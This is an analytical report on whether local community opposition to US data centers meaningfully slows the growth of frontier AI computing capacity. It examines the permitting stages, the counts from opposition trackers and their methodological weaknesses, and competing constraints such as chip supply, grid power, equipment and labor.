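# Whether community opposition can slow the growth of frontier AI compute

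## How AI data centers get built and where communities can stop them

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of networked computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Most of the very large ones that AI companies need are in the United States. Residents across the country have organized against new data centers over electricity bills, water, noise, lost farmland and secrecy, and local governments have refused or frozen many projects. When a project is refused, the developer loses a site. Whether AI companies also end up with less computing power depends on how data centers get built, how long the work takes, and how easily developers can move it elsewhere.

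Frontier AI compute is the computing power available to the few companies that train and run the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. It comes from specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) plus custom designs from Google and Amazon. For a long time, developers could rent the small amount they needed. Further growth now requires new large data centers, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out, so a county board's zoning vote can now affect AI's growth.

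### Why the sites are so large

To train a model, chips work through a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. A frontier training run can use 100,000 chips or more, and companies pack them close together because they constantly exchange results. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the construction boom through satellite images and permits. Its explainer *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. At that rate, a gigawatt (GW), or a million kilowatts, would supply about a million homes or somewhat under 10,000 racks. Companies therefore build campuses, single sites that often have several buildings sharing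 land and a power supply.

Companies could split a training run across several sites to use spare power wherever they found it, but this would add network links that can fail. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for two more years, though it called this far from clear. One reason it gives is that a single 5 GW site needs approval in one place, while five 1 GW sites need it in five. With single-site training, opponents have fewer local governments to appeal to, but each government's vote covers far more compute.

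The other job is serving users, which the industry calls inference. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the machines for this don't have to be near cities. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so distance adds roughly a thousandth to the wait. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* gives location more weight. It describes inference as driving construction in and near metropolitan areas, where connections are quick, and forecasts that inference will take more than half of all AI compute by 2030. The two views partly concern different uses, since self-driving cars and video games need instant replies and chatbots mostly don't. Epoch AI's numbers are persuasive for ordinary language-model work, and they imply that a frontier company can usually serve its users without building in any particular town.

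Electricity limits where a campus can be built much more. According to the same explainer, developers favor Texas, the Midwest and the South because natural gas is plentiful there and regulation is lighter.

### From land option to running chips

A developer needs a series of agreements and permits, and different people control each one. These are the usual stages, though the order varies and several often run at once.

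| Stage | What the developer gets | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | The right to buy a site at a fixed price within a fixed period | The landowner |
| Rezoning | Permission to build on land zoned for farms, homes or another use | The city council or county board, usually on advice from a planning commission |
| Utility agreement | A commitment to supply a certain number of megawatts by a certain date, with terms on who pays for new lines | The electric utility, and in some states its regulator |
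| Water and air permits | A water supply, and permission to run backup generators or gas turbines | The local water system; the state or local environmental agency |
| Construction | Building permits and inspections | The building department, on technical grounds; a court |
| Power connection | A working substation and live lines | The utility or grid operator, which can postpone the date |
| Chip installation | Working racks, cooling and network | No local body; the chip supplier sets the delivery date |

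Residents have the most power at the rezoning stage because the vote is political. Council members can refuse because they think a data center is wrong for the land, or because they expect to lose their seats if they approve it. An air permit, by contrast, depends largely on whether the equipment meets a written standard. In San Marcos, Texas, a developer proposed a $1.5 billion campus of five buildings whose power demand could have reached 2.5 times the city's peak load. More than 100 residents spoke against it, and the council blocked it by voting 5–2 against rezoning, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*, a trade-press review of cases from early 2026.

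Other projects never reach a vote. In *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, an Associated Press article, Levy (2026) reported that developers withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat. The project would have funded half the city's budget. Such a withdrawal counts as a cancellation, while a project that is still pending but behind schedule counts as delayed. A consumer campaigner told Levy that more than a dozen projects had lost rezoning petitions in Indiana alone. One Chicago developer said that even builders who had secured power were thinking of selling their sites if they feared a zoning defeat.

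Some refusals come even earlier. Data Center Frontier reports that New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed data centers from the permitted uses in a redevelopment plan before anyone had filed a proposal, and that potential projects around Edwardsville, Illinois, stalled while the developer was still surveying sites. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition. Its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) calls such early action a new phase, with state and local governments from Alaska to Florida acting before specific projects arrive. Some of these governments use moratoriums, which are temporary legal freezes on approving or building data centers.

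Secrecy helps explain why so many fights start at the rezoning hearing, which may be the first residents hear of a project. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials had known about a planned campus for a year when the city released emails confirming it, days before a rezoning vote in October 2025. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers by stance, then grouped the opponents' arguments. The largest group, at 43%, was about strain on resources such as water and power, followed by contested or secretive siting at 34%. Reddit users are a poor sample of rural counties, but the complaint about siting matches what Hermantown's residents told Levy.

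A project is harder to stop once it has been approved. In most states, a developer who holds valid permits and has done substantial work gains a legal right to finish, so opponents are left to argue in court that officials broke their own rules. In Coweta County, Georgia, more than 8,000 people joined a Facebook group against a campus called Project Sail, but the county board approved it 3–2 and the group turned to a legal fight (Shah, *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, *Time*, 2026). Lordstown, Ohio, which hosts a site in OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate building program, has banned data centers, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes the ban as applying to future ones.

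Environmental permits can still obstruct a project after its zoning is settled. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. Epoch AI estimates that diesel generators big enough for a gigawatt campus could reach that limit after running for a few hours. However, it also notes that xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them.

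The cases and the law both suggest that communities mostly stop campuses before construction begins, though the cases are examples, not a count of refusals by stage.

### When a refused campus would have opened

The stages before construction have no standard length. Hermantown's campus was on hold in January 2026, about fifteen months after officials learned of it. Project Sail became public at the start of 2025 and was still in dispute in July 2026. Both projects were contested, so they probably moved more slowly than most.

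Construction is easier to time because it shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI measures from when land clearing becomes visible or a permit records the start of work to the first sign that a building is running. Without better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, racks and networking. The sites it tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, took two years. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis was reportedly ready in only 122 days, but xAI put it in an existing factory.

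Suppose a campus loses its rezoning vote in December 2026. Even if the developer had every other approval and would have started work the next day, the first building would have opened between early 2028 and mid-2030, given those construction times. It would have opened later if permits or a utility agreement were still outstanding. Developers usually open these sites in stages, so the other buildings would have followed over months or years.

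So the refusals of 2026 hardly affect the compute due in 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only once construction has started, and the five biggest on its list by planned size all have completion dates in 2027 or 2028. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment alone. A zoning refusal elsewhere doesn't directly affect these sites, but late power connections could still delay them, as could local votes if they need more land. Talen Energy lost such a vote in Montour County, Pennsylvania, when it asked to rezone additional land for a data center expansion.

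### The scale of AI compute and of the opposition

The largest known AI data center in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates its IT power, the capacity for computing equipment alone, at 1,246 MW, and its computing power as equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a yardstick. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is next at 1,037 MW, followed by OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database together have 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. About one in five of the IT power estimates is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4. The database is also incomplete, and in September, when it had 86 sites, it covered about 44% of the world's AI compute.

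Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site is doubling every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

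Blocking a campus with a total site capacity of 1 GW would prevent the addition of about a twentieth of what those 99 sites have today. By the time the campus would have opened, their total would be much larger, so the lost share would be smaller.

Opponents have many projects to contest. Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, counted more than 1,500 new data centers in development for the Pew Research Center. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reported 833 opposition groups across 49 states in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier number. Shah cites a count of more than 300 cities, towns and counties with bans or moratoriums. Opposition extends beyond activists. In a national poll from late August, reported in YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their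 community* (2026), 51% called new data centers bad for the country and 20% called them good. None of these figures measures lost capacity. Estimates of losses exist, such as the $64 billion of planned investment halted in the third quarter of 2026 that McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double*, but planned investment is not a direct measure of working chips.

### Three meanings of "slow"

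People who say that opposition is slowing AI can mean at least three different things, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

They may mean that opposition slows a project. San Marcos settles that: the council voted, and the developer could not build there as planned.

People who say community opposition slows AI compute may mean that it slows the growth of national capacity. That is true only if the United States has less computing power in some year than it would have had without the opposition. Opposition doesn't reduce national capacity if the developer builds the same campus in another county on the same schedule, or if a shortage of electricity or equipment would have kept the data center from operating anyway. Data Center Frontier expects expansion to slow where resistance is strongest and developers to turn to friendlier jurisdictions, which could happen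 without any national slowdown.

Or they may mean that opposition slows frontier AI worldwide. Many data centers have little to do with frontier AI, and Epoch AI says that even at AI sites, outsiders often can't tell who uses the machines. If canceling an American campus frees up 100,000 chips and a company installs them in another country, American capacity falls but the world total stays the same. The world total falls only if chips sit idle because no powered building is available, or if chipmakers make fewer chips because there aren't enough buildings. Frontier AI could also slow without a large national slowdown. A handful of companies do the biggest training runs on a handful of campuses, and losing one of those campuses could set a company back while barely changing the national total.

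## What the counts of blocked and delayed projects measure

Most public claims about how much opposition hinders the AI build-out come from two trackers, Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro. For the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch reported 75 disrupted projects worth about $130 billion, and Heatmap Pro reported 20 worth $41.7 billion. Both reports can be right, because Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, while Heatmap Pro counts only cancelled ones. Converting either tracker's totals into computing power requires assumptions that can change the result more than tenfold.

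### How the trackers work

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) describes as a supplier of research to AI companies and other American technology firms. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers 2023 to March 2025. For that report, analysts used language models to help them review local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They covered 28 states where the big cloud companies had projects above 50 MW in planning or development.

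A project counted as blocked if an authority had refused it or if the developer had withdrawn it in response to local opposition. A pending project counted as delayed if it faced a lawsuit or an extended regulatory review.

Heatmap Pro is the market intelligence service of Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate. According to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), the service continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts cancellations that follow sustained local opposition. Heatmap began tracking data center fights in spring 2025 and called its early data preliminary and probably an undercount. Its figures for 2023 and 2024 may therefore miss some cases, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

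Both trackers sell this information. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* is a free summary, and only the paid report has full project-level data. Heatmap Pro is a subscription product. Their customers want to know about local opposition because it threatens investments, so both companies benefit when the threat looks serious. That doesn't mean they inflate their figures, but it is a reason to check the figures against the project lists, which outsiders mostly can't see.

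Carbon Direct, a climate consultancy now called Relae, runs a third tracker. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) uses it to describe 46 projects that opposition stopped or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. The tracker has narrower rules, under which a project must have at least 100 MW of announced load or an explicit AI purpose, and opposition must have directly caused the refusal, reversal or stall. Projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble getting a grid connection, don't qualify. The company advises businesses including Microsoft, and the report recommends that developers invest in earlier community engagement.

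The three trackers aren't independent. Carbon Direct used Data Center Watch to find projects and cites Heatmap. Gutierrez also gives six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 by May 2026, which add up to more than the 46 projects in the dataset. Those yearly figures match Heatmap's. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) repeats them and credits Heatmap, so their appearance in several places doesn't make them better supported.

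### The two series side by side

The Data Center Watch figures below come from its own reports and from Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The Heatmap figures come from its October article and its *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026), and from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*.

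| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Included in a 16-project list running to March 2025, worth $64 billion | 2 projects |
| 2024 | Included in the same list | 6 projects |
| 2025 | At least 48 projects, $156 billion | At least 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | 20 projects, 3.5 GW, $41.7 billion |
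| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | No separate figure |
| Third quarter of 2026 | No figure | About $130 billion |

The gigawatts here are total electricity demand, so they include cooling and other overhead as well as the computers.

Data Center Watch counted 120 blocked or delayed projects in the first half of 2026, 2.5 times as many as in all of 2025, but their combined value was only about 1.3 times as high. The average project was therefore worth about half as much as in 2025. The 120 is a sum that may count some projects twice, since a project delayed in March could still have been delayed in June.

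TechSpot also reports that the second quarter's 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in those months. That share doesn't represent new data centers nationwide, because a group that studies opposition will tend to find contested projects. The 45 projects are about 3% of the more than 1,500 data centers that Pew counted in development across the country.

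### Two estimates for the third quarter

Heatmap's October article put this year's cancellations at no less than $260 billion, with about half of that in the three months to the end of September. Relae's estimate for the same three months was $64 billion. It counted 16 stopped projects, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. Local governments formally denied seven of them and ended four with zoning bans, as McLaren reports, and developers withdrew the other five. (Johnson's article also gives a total of $271 million since 2024, which must be a slip for billions.)

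The $130 billion and $64 billion figures are estimates of roughly the same thing, so adding them together would double-count projects. Relae's narrower rules probably explain some of the gap, and prices may explain more. A single project could account for all of it. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions a proposed $100 billion campus in Utah. If one tracker counted a cancellation that size and the other left it out, their totals would differ by more than Relae's total for the quarter.

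Heatmap's new total is also hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. It leaves about $130 billion for January to June. If Heatmap's first-quarter figure of $41.7 billion still holds, second-quarter cancellations came to about $88 billion, more than the $68 billion that Data Center Watch reported for blocked and delayed projects combined in that quarter. Either the two trackers cover different projects, or they value the same ones differently, or Heatmap has raised its first-quarter figure. A revision seems likely, because Heatmap describes the October values as new, larger than other estimates, and drawn from public records and financial information.

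Data Center Watch and Heatmap both report $130 billion, but Data Center Watch's figure is for the first quarter and includes delays, while Heatmap's is for the third quarter and excludes them. Data Center Watch's first report and Relae both give $64 billion, but the period covered by that report ended eighteen months before Relae's quarter did.

Heatmap compares its $260 billion total with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI in 2026, and suggests that the backlash may be meaningfully reducing the boom. The comparison is weak because the $800 billion is one year's spending, while the value of a canceled project is everything the developer planned to spend on it, often over several years. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* gives a closer match, valuing 3,146 American projects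 due to start construction between 2026 and 2030 at roughly $3 trillion. Heatmap's total is about 9% of that, though many of those projects may never start either.

### Delays, revivals and duplicates

Data Center Watch's first report counted $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed, so only 28% of the total value was in projects that had stopped. The public totals for 2026 combine the two categories, and news coverage sometimes reports delayed projects as blocked. The headline of Stan's article, for instance, credited grassroots groups with blocking all 75 projects in the first-quarter total.

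The delays vary widely in length and in the size of the project. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused a permit in March 2024 and the city council granted approval in August, which delayed the developer by five months. Data Center Watch listed that project at $79 million, the price the developer paid for the property. The same list includes the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which made up more than half of the total value of delayed projects and was still in court in March 2025.

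Capacity multiplied by time is a better measure of a delay than a dollar total, which gives a project the same weight whether it lost five months or five years. A 1 GW campus that opens a year late loses one gigawatt-year of computing, and one that opens five months late loses about 0.4 gigawatt-years. The loss stops growing once the campus is running.

Some of the projects counted as blocked were later revived. The largest on the first list was a $14 billion campus on the edge of Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in spring 2024. By August, Tract had announced a similar project in the Buckeye area with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the full $14 billion stayed in the blocked total and made up more than three-quarters of it.

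DC Blox withdrew its plan for a $500 million data center in Henrico County, Virginia, and three months later proposed one on the same site with a third of the floor area. The tracker still lists the project as blocked, although its own rules say a revived project should be reclassified as delayed. These totals don't subtract projects that return, so they can't be used to tell whether stopped projects usually come back.

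One developer's search for a site can also produce more than one entry. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion proposal in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024, and faced opposition that summer to another in neighboring Burns Harbor. The list includes the first as blocked and the second as delayed, though they may have been two attempts to build one campus.

Carbon Direct's figures have a similar problem. According to Gutierrez, developers withdrew 20 of the 46 projects before a vote, and another 14 were merely stalled by a moratorium, a lawsuit, an election or an unresolved rezoning. The report's summary nevertheless describes the entire total, more than $170 billion, as canceled, while its detailed range is $137–172 billion.

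A withdrawal can be tactical. Google withdrew a roughly $1 billion project in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the deciding vote. It could then refile after three months, whereas a denial would have meant waiting a year.

### Why a project stopped

The trackers also have to decide whether opposition was the cause. Data Center Watch warns in its first report that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because utilities, infrastructure, incentives and the market all affect a project. Rogelberg found similar caveats in Data Center Watch's report on early 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline Climate's estimate that as many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late. That estimate covers delays of every kind, so it doesn't measure opposition.

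Accounts of a single case can differ, as they do for Tract's withdrawal in Arizona. Data Center Watch reports that residents pressured local authorities to refuse the rezoning. According to Gutierrez, the project never reached a public hearing and drew almost no public testimony. Tract withdrew because of growing local organizing and letters from professional planners in the two cities, who objected to the building heights and the land use. Both accounts involve local opposition, but in Gutierrez's account the planners might have objected even without a protest.

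In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its proposal for a 250 MW campus after protests and petitions. Rogelberg reports that the developer attributed the withdrawal to a change in zoning rules that had delayed construction. The case belongs in the count if pressure from residents produced the new rules, but it may not if the rules were coming anyway.

Developers don't have to disclose that a lender or tenant dropped out, and they can easily blame a hostile hearing instead. The trackers rely mostly on public records and news reports, so they will sometimes credit opponents with stopping a project that had already failed for lack of money or power. It's hard to tell how often this happens. Carbon Direct excludes projects that failed because of grid problems, but this helps only when someone has reported those problems.

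Data Center Watch's list describes local objections to all six blocked projects. Exponent's criticism goes too far in claiming that opponents hadn't contested several of the large ones, and that these were cases of a company resubmitting a plan nearby. Exponent seems to have mistaken the tracker's rule about resubmissions for a description of particular cases.

### Projects that may never have been built

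The most serious objection to these counts is that many of the stopped projects were never likely to produce any computing power. Announcing a campus costs little compared with building one. In Texas, for example, the grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new large connections by April 2026, over 87% of them from data centers. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) judged 311 GW of the data center demand there to be phantom. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction.

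They argue that opponents often stop rezonings that exist only on paper but rarely stop funded projects that are underway. Most of the publicized cancellations, they write, involved projects with no equipment on order, no grid agreement and no opening date in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. Its forecast for data centers that rent out space changed by less than 5%.

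That second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Most campuses that lose a rezoning vote in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so a forecast for the end of 2026 should barely change even if every stopped project was real. The lack of equipment is ambiguous too. Uptime Institute likewise found that cancellations usually come during land acquisition, zoning or planning, and that nothing had been built in the early-2026 cases it examined. But every existing data center also went through a stage with no equipment or building, so a project without them may be speculative or just at an early stage.

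Knuhtsen and colleagues offer a better test. They consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source, and approved permits. Data Center Watch and Heatmap don't sort projects this way in their public totals. Rezoning fights happen before a project has its permits, so most refused projects would need both land and power to pass this test.

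Duplicate sites can also inflate the counts. Large operators normally buy or reserve land in several places, according to the same paper. A company that needs one campus might pursue three sites and expect to use whichever is approved first. If a county refuses one of them, a tracker records the loss of a full campus, though the company may have lost only a spare site.

At least some of the stopped projects were serious. Google was behind the one in Franklin Township. Amazon had won a permit for its campus in Warrenton, Virginia, before voters removed the council members who had approved it and a court ruled the permit illegal. But Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expects only about 10% of the projects currently underway to be completed, according to Gizmodo. SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to say that public trackers are unreliable, since it sells an alternative,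 but Freed's estimate is consistent with its claim.

### From dollars to gigawatts

Heatmap's figures for the first quarter of 2026 include both money and power, so they imply a price:

$41.7 billion ÷ 3.5 GW ≈ $12 billion per GW

Carbon Direct uses the same rate, $12 million per MW, when a developer discloses only the capacity. Two projects on Data Center Watch's first list come out slightly lower, at $10 million per MW: a $3 billion, 300 MW campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, and DC Blox's original $500 million, 50 MW proposal. These are rough numbers. Heatmap says only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so its dollar and gigawatt totals may not cover exactly the same projects.

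At $12 billion per GW, Data Center Watch's $130 billion for the same quarter would be about 10.8 GW, more than half of the 20.4 GW of total site power at the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database.

But the price per GW depends heavily on whether it includes the chips, which usually cost more than the building around them. Gutierrez notes that announced investments may include or exclude computing equipment, land and on-site power, and that the tracker doesn't adjust for this. If a campus with its chips costs $40 billion per GW, a round number chosen only for illustration, then $130 billion represents about 3.3 GW. If only half of the money came from announcements that included chips, the total would be about 7 GW.

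The $130 billion includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones. If the blocked share was 28%, as in Data Center Watch's first report, blocked projects accounted for about $37 billion. That is close to the $41.7 billion that Heatmap originally reported for the quarter, which suggests that the two trackers' totals differed mostly because only one included delays. The match could be a coincidence, since the 28% comes from a sample of 16 older projects, two of which make up most of its total.

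The last step is to estimate how many of the stopped projects would have opened if nobody had objected. Freed's 10% gives a low figure. A more generous assumption of one half might suit projects that had reached a public hearing.

| Assumption about the $130 billion | Capacity |
|---|---|
| All of it lost, at $12 billion per GW | 10.8 GW |
| All of it lost, at $40 billion per GW | 3.3 GW |
| Only 28% stopped, at $12 billion per GW | 3.0 GW |
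| As above, and half would have opened | 1.5 GW |
| As above, but only a tenth would have opened | 0.3 GW |

The last two rows still don't adjust for developers building elsewhere, and they count delays as no loss. They also include all data centers, not just those that frontier AI companies would have used. Still, 0.3 to 1.5 GW is a more reasonable starting point for one quarter's loss than 11 GW. The same conversion is less reliable for Heatmap's $260 billion. At $12 billion per GW, that would be almost 22 GW, but the October revaluation may have used prices that include more equipment, in which case the $12 billion rate no longer applies.

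Other errors lower the counts. Heatmap considers its totals an undercount, partly because many developers keep their budgets private. It also leaves out some projects that state moratoriums have stalled. Only 15 of Carbon Direct's 46 projects have a disclosed capacity, and those alone total 8.2 GW. No tracker can count a campus that a developer quietly decided not to propose because a county looked hostile.

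Despite these problems, the growth in cancellations is probably real. Heatmap's count quadrupled in 2025, while the electricity used by American data centers grew by about 22%. The share of contested projects that end in cancellation also seems to have risen, from about 40% in Heatmap's review of 2025 to about half in October 2026. More proposed projects would lead to more cancellations, but wouldn't by themselves make a contested project more likely to fail. The counts are therefore good evidence of gross disruption, meaning planned building that local opposition has stopped or delayed. The amount of computing power lost is smaller, and no tracker measures it.

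## Whether local consent or something else is the binding constraint

New AI capacity needs chips, buildings with live electricity, and money to pay for both. Having more of one doesn't make up for too little of another, so the amount that opens in a given period follows a simple rule:

capacity opened = the smallest of (chips delivered, powered buildings ready, money available)

All three are measured in gigawatts of computing, and the smallest is the binding constraint. A refused campus therefore reduces capacity only if powered buildings are already the scarcest input or the refusal makes them the scarcest. The table uses invented numbers for a year in which money is plentiful and refusals remove 2 GW of buildings.

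| Chips delivered | Powered buildings without refusals | Powered buildings with refusals | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 13 GW | 11 GW | None |
| 10 GW | 11 GW | 9 GW | 1 GW |
| 13 GW | 10 GW | 8 GW | 2 GW |

Likewise, a single site can't open until it has local approval, electricity, equipment and workers, so whichever arrives last sets the opening date. Suppose a utility needs three years to build a substation. A one-year rezoning fight causes no delay if the utility keeps working through it, but the site opens a year late if the utility won't start until the zoning is final.

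The rule is less exact for the country as a whole, because a company can ship chips anywhere but can't move a grid connection. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a region with plenty of power may still have little to spare where a developer wants to connect a campus. The inputs also affect each other over time, since chipmakers will build fewer factories if they expect too few data centers.

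### Chips and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, has said all year that it can't keep up with demand. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he had asked the big cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They told him that they had started arranging it five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Those customers wanted TSMC to expand, so they had a reason to play down other problems. But Wei said he had also looked into turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no shortage.

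In June, Wei told shareholders that it would be "a long time" before TSMC could meet demand (Quartz, 2026). In October, he said the gap was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by Chiam, Xie and Wang of SemiAnalysis (2026), explains why the gap is hard to close. All the main families of AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer manufacturing process in 2026. The paper estimates that AI will take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't quickly add more capacity because it must first build the cleanrooms that house the machines. Memory is also in short supply. The fast memory in AI chips uses about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and phones, PCs and servers compete for the same factories.

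Small shifts in chip supply can affect AI compute more than many zoning votes combined. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 smartphone wafers on this process to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. Mughees and colleagues put the power draw of a 72-GPU rack at 190 to 230 kilowatts, so those chips would need about 2 GW. That is more than the 0.3 to 1.5 GW estimated for one quarter's refusals under the more skeptical assumptions, though it compares a full year's wafers with a single quarter's refusals, and the extra chips would also need memory.

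BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, disagrees that chips are scarce. In July it found more than enough chip manufacturing underway to meet demand, according to Latitude Media. The two views may concern different periods, since BloombergNEF was forecasting data center capacity to 2035 and SemiAnalysis was mostly describing the next two years.

TSMC's schedule fits that explanation. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC's second Arizona factory should start 3-nanometer production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. So even if the chip shortage now keeps refusals from reducing total capacity, it may have eased by 2028, when the first of the campuses refused in 2026 would have opened.

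### Electricity, equipment and workers

Electricity is the biggest obstacle to building data centers, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. By its count, reported in Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*, developers are still seeking power for about 600 GW of proposed American data centers and have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities for another 183 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the wait for a grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. But the 183 GW is about nine times the site power of the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, so a shortage of agreements alone wouldn't stop near-term growth. That growth also depends on utilities delivering the promised power on time.

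OpenAI had to delay a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast because of a utility problem, according to *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026). The campus would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta.

Developers had begun to scale back their expansion plans before most of the local refusals of 2026. Munis (2026) reports Wood Mackenzie's finding that they added 25 GW of planned capacity in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, as power grids neared their limits.

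New power supply takes years to add. At the end of 2025, 1,312 GW of power plants and 749 GW of storage were waiting to connect to American grids, according to Mughees and colleagues. Many of those projects may never be built. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) suggests, based on county records from 2010 to 2024, that local generating capacity rises about three years after a county's first data center opens. The estimate is very uncertain, and its range includes no increase at all.

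Equipment is also slow to arrive. Wood Mackenzie puts the average wait for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid at more than three years. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several large manufacturers have sold out their main equipment lines for three to four years, and that buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10% to 15% up front to hold a place in the queue. When a buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next buyer. So if transformers are the scarcest input and a county rejects a campus that had ordered some, another campus gets them sooner and total national compute may barely change.

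Labor shortages are harder to quantify, but Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) lists them, along with supply chain shortages, as the most common causes of delay. An executive at the energy company Voltus, quoted by Latitude Media, says too few people can do the sophisticated electrical work that a large on-site power system needs. Developers are responding by using factory-built sections, which need less skilled work on site, and by offering higher wages and worker housing, as at OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

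Money is not scarce for the largest companies. Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026. But smaller developers have to borrow, and BloombergNEF says first-time developers are behind most new projects.

Finished data center space does seem to be scarce. Vincent (2026) reports figures from the real-estate firm CBRE showing that vacancy in the main data center markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 despite record construction. That would be hard to explain if only chips were scarce. However, a hall counts as occupied once a tenant has leased it, even if the tenant's chips haven't arrived.

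### Sightline's forecast of late openings

The best-known estimate of how much these shortages delay construction comes from Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy and infrastructure. Its February 2026 study tracked 777 data centers larger than 50 MW, totaling 190 GW, that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Sightline Climate (2026) found that only about 5 GW of this capacity was under construction. The other 11 GW had not progressed beyond the announcement, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not open by the end of the year.

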